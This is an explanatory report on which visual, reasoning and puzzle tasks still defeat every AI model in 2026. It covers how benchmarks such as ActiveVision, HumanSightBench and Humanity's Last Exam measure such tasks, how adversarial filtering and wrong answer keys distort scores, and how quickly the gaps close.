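# Capabilities that remain hard for every current AI model, and why they matter for deployment

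## What counts as hard for every model

Some tasks are too hard for every AI model available at a given time, including models that excel at others. People who test models look for these tasks because average scores don't show them and because the list changes whenever a stronger model comes out.

In November 2026 the list still included some surprisingly simple tasks, even though a model had just helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are spread out. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November after working with Anthropic's model Claude, as *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported. OpenAI had released a solution to another famous problem, Navier–Stokes, in September. The Riemann proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language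 in which a computer can check every step of an argument. One day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language's mathematics library, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check with two proof checkers, neither of which found an error.

A week before the proof appeared, *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported how eight models did on 2,876 questions about pictures. The team kept only questions that ordinary adults could answer by looking, normally within a minute and with three reviewers in full agreement. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, answered 65.6% of the questions correctly in at least one of three tries. On counting questions it scored 27.5%, and no other model did better. One picture has a speech bubble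 with the misspelled word "cirto", which four leading models read as "Grito", Spanish for "shout", on all twelve tries. These results overstate how often models make mistakes in everyday use, because the team had first removed questions that models already answered well.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) tested six models on ActiveVision, a set of 85 picture puzzles such as following a rope through its crossings. The best model solved nine of the 85 and Claude Fable 5 solved three, while three human participants averaged 96.1%.

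Such failures matter to both users and safety assessors. Users need to know what they can delegate, and switching supplier does not help with a weakness that all models share. Safety assessors, who judge whether a model could cause serious harm, need to know what models cannot do, because a harmful plan that depends on a missing ability will probably fail. The two groups need different measurements.

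### The basic terms

A *capability* is an ability that many different tasks draw on, such as following a path in an image or planning a sequence of steps. Evaluators infer a capability from performance on *tasks*, which are kinds of problem. They measure that performance with *items*, the individual questions in a test. ActiveVision has five tasks for following a connected structure, including tracing a maze and following a chain of arrows. Each task has five items, and each item is a picture with a question and a correct answer. In tests of longer work, one item may be a whole job.

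A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models available at the time of a test. Models soon lose this status, so a result about frontier models from 2024 applies to systems that few people would now choose.

A *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. It can affect a score more than the choice of model does. Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5% of the ActiveVision items when it had only the picture and the question. When Zhang and colleagues ran it inside Claude Code, which lets a model write and run its own programs, it solved 50.6%.

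A *verifier* is the program, person or model that decides whether an answer is correct. Lean's proof checker is a very strict verifier. ActiveVision uses a program that compares the model's answer with the right one, ignoring only differences such as spacing and capital letters. Su and colleagues used another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to compare each HumanSightBench answer with the reference, and they provide no manual audit of its decisions. A verifier's error can make a correct answer look like a failure, so any account of what models cannot do should include the choice of verifier.

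### Four rules for calling a capability universally hard

A capability or item is *universally hard* when all, or nearly all, models in a named set fail it on a named date and under a named test setup. This definition doesn't specify what it means to fail a capability, since a model may get some items right and others wrong. Evaluators have used at least four rules to decide this, and the rules give conflicting results more often than one might expect.

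The 80% rule counts a capability as hard if all the models, or at least about half of them, score under 80%. It comes from *EUREKA* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which compared models and used this rule of thumb to choose tests that had not reached *saturation*, where the best models score so high that a test no longer separates them. The rule is less suited to the more demanding task of finding abilities that every model lacks.

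Under the lowest-failure rule, a skill counts as hard for every model if even the model that fails at it least still fails often. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) ranked visual skills this way in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*.

The all-fail rule applies to single items and identifies the *all-fail set*, the items in a test that no evaluated model solved. In an earlier round of HumanSightBench, all eight models failed 461 of the 2,876 items (16.0%) on all three tries. Among the counting items, the share was 61.8%.

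The human-gap rule requires that people succeed where models fail. Without it, the hardest items would include problems that nobody can solve. Until Alpöge's proof, for example, the Riemann hypothesis would have satisfied the all-fail rule, but no person had proved it either.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the rules' results can differ. Suppose four models, A to D, each attempt 100 items for each of four capabilities, once per item. The first four columns of numbers give the percentage of items each model solves.

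| Capability | A | B | C | D | Models under 80% | Lowest failure rate | Possible size of all-fail set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading signs | 52 | 55 | 50 | 58 | 4 of 4 | 42% | 0 to 42 items |
| Planning | 85 | 40 | 45 | 30 | 3 of 4 | 15% | 0 to 15 items |
| Arithmetic | 95 | 97 | 92 | 99 | 0 of 4 | 1% | 0 to 1 item |
| Following a path | 4 | 0 | 11 | 7 | 4 of 4 | 89% | 78 to 89 items |

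All the rules classify arithmetic as easy and following a path as hard, but they differ on planning. Three of the four models score below 80% on planning, so it counts as hard under the 80% rule. Yet model A fails only 15% of the planning items, and a user who wants plans can pick model A. The lowest-failure rule reflects this by giving planning 15%, compared with 42% for reading signs and 89% for following a path. A plain average would also be misleading, because the four models have an average score of 50% on planning and about 54% on reading signs, which makes planning look harder.

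Another weakness of the 80% rule is that its result depends on how many weak models the evaluator includes. With enough of them in the set, half the models will fall below the 80% line on almost any capability. Adding a model cannot raise the lowest failure rate, because the new model either beats the previous best or changes nothing. But the lowest-failure rule has no natural cut-off. Whether 42% is "high" depends on the use, so an evaluator has to choose a threshold and defend it.

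Neither rule establishes whether there is any item that every model fails. In the signs row, Model D solves 58 items and fails 42. If the other three models also fail those 42, the all-fail set has 42 items. But the models might fail on different items. Their successes total 215 (52 + 55 + 50 + 58), more than enough to cover all 100 items, so it is also possible that at least one model solved each sign and the all-fail set is empty. An evaluator needs item-by-item results to distinguish these cases.

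Very low scores are an exception, because they guarantee that there are some items no model solved. On path-following, the four models have only 22 successes in total, so even if no two of them solved the same item, 78 of the 100 items would remain unsolved. In general, with one attempt per item, the number of items that every model failed is at least the total number of items minus the models' combined successes, and at most the number that the best model failed. On ActiveVision, the six models had 30 successes on 85 items, so there are at least 55 items that no model solved.

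The invented table has no human results, so the human-gap rule cannot be applied to it. An evaluator has to collect that evidence separately. HumanSightBench uses it to select each item, while three people took the whole ActiveVision test.

### Repeated attempts

A model may answer the same question differently each time. Asked to count the rings of a given colour in one HumanSightBench picture, GPT-6-Astra answered 56, then 78, then 121, when the correct count was 106. Balachandran and colleagues found that three identical runs of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro disagreed on 26% of a sample of questions, even with the setting that controls randomness at zero. One attempt per question is therefore weak evidence that a model can or cannot do something.

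Evaluators summarise repeated attempts in two ways. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

If a model succeeds 90% of the time, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds (pass@4) is 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99%. But the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

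Pass^4 matters to someone who gives a model four invoices to process and does not plan to check them. Pass@4 matters to someone who can easily recognise a good answer and discard the rest. It also matters to a safety assessor, since a person with harmful aims can keep trying and may need only one success. The gap between the two measures is just as wide at low success rates. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a pass^4 of 0.01%, which makes it useless for unattended work, but a pass@4 of about 34%, which a safety assessor could not dismiss.

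The formulas assume independent attempts at equally difficult items, but real tests often don't meet these assumptions. If a model always solves 90 of a test's 100 items and never solves the other 10, its pass@4 and pass^4 are both 90%. The "Grito" answers look like this kind of consistent failure, while the ring counts look more like random ones. HumanSightBench reports pass@3, the more lenient measure, so its 65.6% is an upper limit on how often the best model would get an item right three times in a row. Su and colleagues warn that the metric does not show repeatable correctness.

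Even a row of failures proves less than it seems to. If a model's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails n independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)^n. For a high p this chance is tiny, so n failures count as strong evidence against a high success rate. By convention, statisticians rule out those values of p that would make the observed run of failures less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

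p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The bound is about 45% with n = 5 and about 9% with n = 33. Getting it below 1% requires 299 attempts, all of them failures.

On five of ActiveVision's 17 tasks, all six models scored zero out of five. One of these tasks asks how many separate closed loops lie in a tangle, and the human participants got every item right. For any one model, though, five failures are compatible with a true success rate on such pictures of up to 45%. The six models' results can't be pooled as 30 independent failures, which would lower that bound to 9.5%, because all six saw the same five pictures, and those may have been unusually difficult. The scores are therefore good evidence that loop counting isn't easy for these models, but they do little to show that the models can never do it.

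### A set of models, a date and a setup

In this field, "universal" always refers to a particular set of models tested on a particular date under a particular setup, not to every possible model. A claim that leaves out the models, date, or setup is hard to interpret.

A claim that a skill is hard for every model can rest on a very small set of models. The skills that Jain and colleagues label "universally hard" are hard for three models from one developer's Qwen family. These models have 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than frontier models have. The label is correct for those three models, but it is weak evidence of how a stronger model would do.

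The 461 items that no model solved in HumanSightBench come from testing done before the results were updated for GPT-6-Astra. Su and colleagues don't give a new count for the updated results, so the number of items that no model can solve may now be smaller.

The setup covers the harness, the number of attempts, how much a model may reason before answering, and the form in which it receives the item. In HumanSightBench, some models received resized pictures and others the originals, while the human reviewers could zoom in. Stated carefully, the ActiveVision result is that in July 2026, without tools and at their highest reasoning settings, none of six named models solved any of five loop-counting items. When Zhang and colleagues let three coding agents write and run their own image-processing programs, the agents still scored zero on loop counting, but Claude Fable 5 improved from 0 of 25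 items to 10 of 25 on the five path-following tasks.

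## Questions chosen because models fail them, and how long they stay hard

Evaluators can build a hard test by trying a large number of questions on the models and keeping only those that every model fails, a method called *adversarial filtering*. The best-known hard tests of 2025 have since become much easier for models, mainly because models improved, but filtering also makes questions look harder at launch than they are.

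### What models could not do in 2024

In 2024, Balachandran and colleagues at Microsoft Research used a mild version of this idea for Eureka, applying their 80% rule to choose whole tests. A test also qualified if only an important part of it met the rule. They ran 12 models from six families, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. None of these is a frontier model today, so Eureka's results describe the models of that time.

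Balachandran and colleagues' summary chart has one line joining the lowest score on each capability and another joining the highest. They treat everything inside the line of lowest scores as solved, and the space beyond the line of highest scores as room for improvement. The line of highest scores is an early drawing of a *shared frontier*, the highest level that any model in a set reaches on each capability. No single model had the top score on every capability. Gemini 1.5 Pro led on recognising objects, for instance, while GPT-4o led on locating them and on spatial reasoning.

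The chart showed wide gaps in three areas. Models were poor at detailed image understanding, such as geometry and finding a route, and most did better when the same problem was given as text. They were also poor at retrieving facts. When a request set several conditions, fewer than 55% of the facts they returned met those conditions, and their answers covered less than 25% of what they should have included. In long texts, all the models could find a single planted fact, but when a question required reasoning across the text, every model got worse as the text grew.

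Progress has been fastest on long texts. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) gave the example of GraphWalks, a test that fills the prompt with a large network of links for the model to trace. Claude Mythos scored 80% on it, while earlier models had scored under 40%.

Factual knowledge is still a relative weakness. In October, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ran an exam with equal numbers of reasoning and knowledge questions. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on reasoning, but on knowledge Claude scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra scored 50%. The questions are more obscure than Eureka's, so these figures don't measure how far the old gap has narrowed.

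The image gap has narrowed but not closed. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of 161 questions about scientific images. With tools for running code and inspecting the images, it answered 103 questions (64%) correctly on all three runs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), from a Google team, tested 18 models on simple questions and traced 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception.

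A newer model can also score higher on average yet fail items that its predecessor solved. Balachandran and colleagues compared older and newer models within the Claude, GPT and Llama families and found several cases where more than 10% of results were worse with the newer model.

### How Humanity's Last Exam filtered its questions

Humanity's Last Exam is the best-known test made by filtering single questions. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describe how they built it:

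1. An expert wrote a question with a short, checkable answer and a full explanation. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.
2. The submission site tried the question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and added two more OpenAI models if the question had no picture. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through.
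3. Reviewers with graduate degrees gave feedback, and the contributors revised their questions. About 6,000 candidates remained.
4. Organisers and expert reviewers approved the final questions. They published most of them and kept a private set, which can reveal whether a model has merely learned the public answers.
5. After the release, the organisers rewarded people who reported errors. They also removed questions whose answers were easy to find on the web. In April 2025 they fixed the public exam at 2,500 questions.

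Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, and about 14% of the questions need a picture. If a model reached the right answer through bad reasoning, the organisers encouraged contributors to adjust the question, for example by adding answer choices. Contributors could therefore fit their questions to the weaknesses of a few models.

### Why low launch scores are partly built in

On the finished exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. The Center for AI Safety and colleagues had used all four models to screen out questions that models could answer, and they write that the low scores are "partially by design". They also warn that small changes in scores near zero are weak evidence of progress.

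For example, suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. On the first run it answers about 300 correctly, and the filter removes them, so its first-run score on the remaining 700 is zero. Since all the questions were equally hard for this model, removing the ones it happened to get right doesn't make the set any harder. On a second run the model will answer about 210 of the 700 correctly, or 30%. Its score would appear to rise from 0% to 30% even though the model hadn't changed.

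The result is different if the model always answers the same 300 questions correctly and always fails the rest. The filter then removes every question the model can answer, so the model also scores zero on the second run. Most real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly and no chance on the other 500. Its average is still 30%, but about 200 of the easier questions and all 500 of the harder ones survive the filter. On the second run, the model will answer about 120 of these 700 correctly, or 17%.

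In general, if μ is the model's average chance of success and V is the variance of that chance across the questions, then

expected second-run score = μ − V/(1 − μ).

The rebound is largest when V is zero, meaning every question is equally hard for the model. Adding more models to the filter does not remove the rebound. If four models each had an independent 30% chance of answering any question correctly, all four would fail only 24% of the questions (0.7⁴), but each model would still answer 30% of those correctly on a new run.

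The launch scores of the four filter models are second-run scores of this kind. They were all 8% or lower, so most of the failures must have been repeatable. DeepSeek R1, which wasn't used in the filtering, scored 8.5% on the questions without pictures, which makes it unlikely that the exam was just a collection of questions that happened to trip up a few particular models. But the scores don't show how these models would have done on expert questions in general, because the filter had rejected roughly four in five attempted submissions.

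A less strict filter avoids the artificial zero. For its October 2026 index, Artificial Analysis started from CritPt v2, a set of 70 research-level physics questions, and removed only the 30 that seven frontier models had each solved on all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40. This kind of filter keeps a test useful for comparing models, but it doesn't identify questions that all of them fail.

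### Confident wrong answers and wrong answer keys

Humanity's Last Exam also asked each model to rate its confidence in its answers. A well-calibrated model is right about half the time when it reports 50% confidence. *Calibration error* is the typical distance between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. GPT-4o had an error of 89 points and o1 had 83, so they were usually sure of answers marked wrong. GPT-5, released later, had an error of 50.

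Filtering inflates this figure too. A model that reports 90% confidence in each of 1,000 answers and gets 900 right is perfectly calibrated. A filter that keeps only the failures leaves 100 questions that the model got wrong with 90% confidence. If the model repeats those mistakes, it will look very overconfident. The exam's results are therefore good evidence that models can be confidently wrong, but they overstate how often this happens with ordinary questions.

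Some of the models' confident answers were correct but marked wrong, because the exam's answer key contained errors. Adversarial filtering increases the share of questions with such errors. Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key and that the models solve 80% of the questions with correct keys. Out of 1,000 submissions, 190 questions with correct keys remain after filtering. Nearly all 50 faulty questions also remain, since a model that answers them correctly appears to have failed. The share of faulty questions therefore rises from 5% to about 21%.

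Human reviewers were supposed to catch these errors, but the organisers did not expect them to verify every solution in full. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientists, found that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions had wrong or misleading answers, as The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The Center for AI Safety and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers overall, and with about 18% in a subset on biology, chemistry and health. The subset figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must object before an answer counts as wrong.

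*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough audit. The team, mostly from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, had experts check the question, answer and explanation for each of the 2,500 items. They passed 668 unchanged and repaired 1,143. They could not settle the other 689, often because the question depended on unstated assumptions or on expertise they lacked. More than 668 of the original answers were right, since some repairs changed only the explanation, which does not affect a model's score.

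One of the faulty questions was about speculative decoding, a technique in which a small, fast model drafts text and a larger model accepts or rejects each word. Models had to give the share of words that would be accepted if one model did both jobs. The official answer was "less than 1", on the grounds that different computer operations produce slightly different numbers. In theory the share is exactly 1, because the two sets of probabilities are identical, but a model that worked this out would have been marked wrong.

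Zhai and colleagues then compared models' scores before and after the repairs, using only questions without pictures. Scores on the whole exam rose by 8 to 12 percentage points. On the items whose question or answer had changed, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28, so much of its apparent overconfidence on those items came from errors in the answer key. But its calibration error on the whole exam fell only from 45 to 36, so the model was still substantially overconfident.

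These gains may be slightly overstated. Alibaba develops its own Qwen models, and the audit used several models to check answers and suggest repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but consulting models could still have biased the process towards the answers models tend to give. The same audit problem affects any list of unsolved tasks, because broken tasks collect there.

### How quickly the scores rose

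Scale AI's research group publishes a running table of results, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, where the best score in autumn 2026 was 54.8%. That is nearly seven times o1's launch score on the same public exam. The highest score on any version comes from HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes it as half reasoning and half knowledge questions, which models answer without tools, and now lists the original exam as a legacy test.

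| Date | Leading model | Score | Questions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | Original exam | Center for AI Safety and colleagues |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | Original exam | Center for AI Safety and colleagues |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | Original, without pictures | Zhai and colleagues |
| Autumn 2026 | Top entry | 54.8% | Original exam | Scale Labs |
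| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | HLE-Diamond | Artificial Analysis |

The last row is for HLE-Diamond, whose questions differ from the original set, so readers cannot tell from the scores alone how much of the increase comes from better questions and how much from a better model.

Errors in the answer key also mean that no model can expect to score 100% on the original exam. If 15% of the official answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 85%. The organisers call this limit the "noise ceiling" and have prepared a replacement exam, HLE-Rolling, for when models reach it. According to Scale Labs, the version released on 17 September 2026 includes corrections from outside experts and replaces some easy questions with harder ones from the private set. Replacing easy questions filters the exam again, so a model may score lower on the new version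 without having become worse.

Scores rose faster on the ARC-AGI tests, which are abstract puzzles that require almost no specialist knowledge. ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new one. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. Eighteen months later OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to the test's organisers, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

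ARC-AGI-3 was meant to be harder for models. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to the same article by Mowshowitz. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

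The adapted setup raised one model's score by almost 30 points, so part of what looked like a missing ability was a poor fit between the model and its harness. Even with the standard setup, scores rose from near zero to more than 70% in eight months. The claim that all models fail these games would have been accurate in March but badly out of date by November.

EnigmaEval may have stayed hard for longer. It contains 1,184 puzzles from puzzle hunts. Solvers must combine pictures, text and general knowledge over many steps, often without being told what the task is. Its normal set comes from hunts for beginners, and its hard set from events such as the MIT Mystery Hunt. In July 2026, Epoch AI's website still described frontier models as scoring "near zero" on the hard set. That description is undated and names no models, so it is weak evidence about newer models. Epoch's chart combines the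 two sets into one score, so it does not show results on the hard set alone.

### What happened to 60 tests

A few famous tests are not enough to support a general rule. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 tests of language models, aged from one month to more than nine years. They call a test *saturated* if its results no longer reliably separate the best models and those models score close to the maximum. If the best models are indistinguishable but still score far below the maximum, the test has *stagnated*. For instance, models may all be stuck at 20% until a new training method lets some of them move ahead of the others.

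To measure this, the team compared the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. They first estimated how large a gap could arise by chance on a test with n items:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n].

They then turned the actual gap into an index between 0 and 1:

index = exp(−((s₁ − s₅)/SE)²).

A value near 1 means that the gap is small compared with chance variation. The team counted values of 0.7 or more as high saturation. Of the 60 tests, 29 had high saturation, including 14 with values of at least 0.9.

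On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the best score in the Scale Labs table is 54.8% and the fifth best is 44.5%, a gap of 10.3 points. The exam has 2,500 questions, so √n is 50, which gives an SE of about 10 points. The gap is almost the same size as the SE, so the index is 0.34, a moderate value.

But the index depends heavily on the formula for chance variation. The usual formula divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divided by √n to prevent a few enormous tests from dominating the results. With the usual formula, the SE for Humanity's Last Exam would be 1.4 points and the index would be practically zero. The ranking is more trustworthy than the count of 29, because when the team applied the usual formula to all 60 tests, the ranking stayed much the same but only 18% of the tests stayed in the same saturation band, out of five.

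The index also can't distinguish a test that models have mastered from one that they all fail, because it uses the best observed score as a stand-in for the test's limit. On an invented test of 1,000 puzzles where the best model scores 2% and the fifth best 1%, the index would be about 0.9. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that top models may cluster at a low level. Some "saturated" tests could therefore be worth keeping for anyone looking for failures that models share.

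The two most consistent predictors of saturation were a test's age and its size. Of tests less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. The link with age was clearer in a statistical model that considered all the factors together. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the saturation index includes the number of items, so the same gap between models counts for more on a larger test.

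Several popular safeguards made no clear difference. Tests with private questions were about as saturated as public ones, but there were only four private tests, too few to rule out a benefit. Multiple-choice tests fared about the same as tests where the model writes its own answer. Multilingual tests looked more durable at first, but they were also newer. Tests written by experts seemed to last longer than other tests of a similar age, but the study only observed existing tests, so it can't establish that expert writing was the cause.

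All 60 tests were text-only, so they provide no evidence about how long tests with pictures stay hard. The largest failures shared across models now seem to be on tests with pictures.

### Whether any of today's gaps will last

These scores suggest that present gaps can close quickly, though they don't prove that all of them will. The Center for AI Safety and colleagues noted that models had gone from near-zero to near-perfect results on earlier tests in a short time. One example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA's hardest part from its index in September because models had saturated it. ARC-AGI-3 is stronger evidence that gaps close quickly, since it was new and people could do all of it, and models still went from under 1% to more than 70% in eight months.

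The main objection is that the tests that stop being hard tend to be of one type. They have precise answers that a program or another model can grade easily, which makes them easy to run and gives developers a clear target for training. Epoch AI considers one recipe for reasoning tests obsolete. It combines text-only questions, easy grading, tasks that take an expert no more than several hours, and a human advantage over models. Epoch expects tests to stay difficult for longer if they drop at least one of these features. For example, an evaluator might ask for a publishable article or software that takes weeks to write.

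Work trials give this objection some support. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that six models all fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The two that lead Epoch's own index of test scores fell short too, although they had done very well on questions with clear answers.

But easy grading cannot be the whole explanation, because some precisely graded tests remain hard. The ActiveVision picture puzzles, for example, have exact answers, and every model failed most of them in July. Epoch staff made a similar test by labelling the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asking models to find the step in the manual that first used each part. The leading models scored around 40%, while Epoch's informal trials suggested that people could finish the task in well under half an hour. Both tests are hard for models because they require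 looking carefully at an image.

The saturation study does not settle the dispute either. It compared answer formats and found that written answers offered no protection, but the objection is about how clearly anyone can define a right answer. A written answer can still be easy to grade, as with a number or a program that must pass a set of tests.

Some small, odd failures may never disappear entirely. In May 2026, Epoch AI gave the example of GPT-5.5 Pro, which regularly got one school-level word problem wrong. Some models also advised walking to a nearby car wash to get a car cleaned. Epoch compares such mistakes to human lapses of attention and thinks they are becoming harder to find. It also suspects that models would usually catch them during a longer task. If so, they matter less for everyday use than their absurdity suggests.

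These scores suggest that a fixed set of short text questions with checkable answers will probably stop being hard within a year or two, even if every model fails it at launch. Assessors who use such a set as evidence that models lack a dangerous ability will probably lose that evidence in the same period. Images, long projects and work that only an expert can judge have fewer long-running results, and the tests described here aren't a reliable basis for predicting when models will catch up.

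## Tests that people find easy and models fail

A wrong answer on Humanity's Last Exam can come from missing knowledge, poor reasoning or a misread diagram, and the score doesn't show which. To try to identify the cause, evaluators use controlled tests. They pick one ability, write items that need little else, and test people on the same items to confirm that they can be solved. They then change one condition at a time, such as the wording or the amount of reasoning, and check whether the failures go away. Many of the simple tasks that models still failed in 2026 involved pictures.

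### Scanning, tracing and comparing in ActiveVision

Zhang and colleagues designed ActiveVision to measure *active observation*, which means going back to a picture repeatedly to check one guess and form the next. People do this without noticing when they trace a tangled rope. ActiveVision's 17 tasks fall into three families.

| Family | Example | Items | Average of six models, no tools | Average of three people |
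|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning the whole picture | Count the separate fields in an aerial photo | 25 | 8.7% | 94.7% |
| Following a structure | List the labelled points along a rope | 25 | 3.3% | 100% |
| Comparing distant parts | Count the shapes that match a template | 35 | 5.7% | 94.3% |

A program draws each item and records the exact answer. It scatters dots at random coordinates, bends outlines into shapes that have no name, and runs paths along random curves. OpenAI's image generator GPT-image-2 then turns the drawing into a photorealistic image with the same positions, counts and labels. For example, loops become ropes on driftwood.

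The randomness is meant to stop a model from describing the picture once in words and then reasoning from the description alone. That shortcut would work for three red circles in a row, but 20 scattered dots have 190 pairwise relations (20 × 19 / 2), and a short description would lose most of them. An early design note, ActiveVision's *Active Vision Benchmark*, lists other shortcuts to block, such as guessing the most common answer. To check for guessing, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the questions without the pictures, and it got two of the 85 right.

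GPT-5.5 had the best score of the six models, 10.6%, when given the pictures and run at its highest reasoning setting. Gemini 3.5 Flash was second with 8.2%. All three people scored at least 94.1%, taking about 34 seconds per item.

More reasoning made little difference. GPT-5.5 scored 2.4% with no reasoning and about eight points higher at the highest reasoning setting, which cost nearly a hundred times as much. Claude Fable 5 did no better when the team spent 31 times as much per item.

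On counting tasks, the models counted too few objects, and the shortfall grew with the true number. On two spot-the-difference tasks, GPT-5.5 without reasoning found 27% of the real differences and wrongly flagged 21% of the identical pairs. At its three highest reasoning settings, it stopped reporting differences altogether, which eliminated the false alarms but meant it missed every real difference.

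### Letting models write their own vision programs

A program can do some of this by measuring instead of looking, for instance by cutting out a template and comparing it with every other shape. Of the three coding agents the team tried, Claude Code solved 50.6% of the items with Fable 5 but only 24.7% with Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex solved 37.6% with GPT-5.5. All three did best on the comparison tasks, solving 43% to 66%. According to the design note, the tasks were also meant to defeat such programs, but this only partly worked.

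The agents' programs often failed on realistic textures, and the agents often missed the errors. On a picture with a cobblestone background, one program detected cracks as lines, and the agent answered 12 regions instead of 10. In a garden maze, another program classified a shadowed hedge as a corridor, and the agent accepted a route through it. Each item took the agents 12 to 15 minutes and cost $2.74 to $7.63 in computing.

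### Do models stop looking at the picture?

Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to models not returning to the image repeatedly. A model converts a picture into *visual tokens*, numerical codes for small patches of the image. It can use these tokens each time it generates another word, but nothing forces it to.

Studies of open models, whose internal workings researchers can inspect, give this explanation some support. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, measured *attention*, the weight that a model puts on each part of its input as it writes. In eight models, attention to the picture peaked near the start of the answer and then declined, while attention to the model's own earlier text grew. When the team deleted all the visual tokens partway through answers, scores often fell very little. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language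 Models* (2026) describes the same early peak. But both studies used ordinary picture tests, where a model may need the picture only at the start of its answer, so ignoring it later may not be a mistake.

In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation more directly. They let a model reason about one picture, replaced it with a similar picture that had a different answer, and added a sentence such as "let me check the image again" to the model's own text. The largest model they tested, a reasoning version of Qwen3-VL, got 88.8% of the replacement pictures right when it saw them fresh, but only 34.1% after a swap. The score recovered to 85.4% when the user asked the model, in a new message, to look again. The model could see the new picture properly, but writing that it would check did not make it do so.

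The swap is artificial, since pictures don't normally change while someone is describing them, and relying on earlier notes is usually sensible. The method also requires access that closed models don't offer, so researchers can't use it on any of the six models in ActiveVision.

ActiveVision's results fit the explanation less well. Models usually went wrong within the first one or two steps of a path, whereas models that started well and then lost touch with the picture would tend to go wrong later. On the three tasks that require an ordered list of everything along a path, no model completed a path in any of 18 test runs. The coding agents made roughly 20 image calls per item and still missed errors that a person would catch at a glance. This suggests that models extract too little detail from each look, however often they look. Failing to return to the picture may make the problem worse,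 but it is probably not the whole cause.

The models were tested only on the realistic photographs, not on the plain drawings underneath. Scores on the drawings would have helped distinguish difficulty following a line from difficulty with shadows and textures.

### What 85 items and three people can show

The gap between people and models is far too large to be due to chance. GPT-5.5 succeeded in nine of 85 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 19%, well below the human scores. The models' ranking is much less certain. Claude Fable 5's three successes give an interval of about 1% to 10%, which overlaps GPT-5.5's, so the test is weak evidence that either model sees better than the other. Results for single tasks are even weaker evidence because each is based on only five pictures.

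The results from three people show that the puzzles are solvable and that GPT-image-2 rarely invalidated the answers when it redrew the scenes, but the sample is too small to show how well most adults would do.

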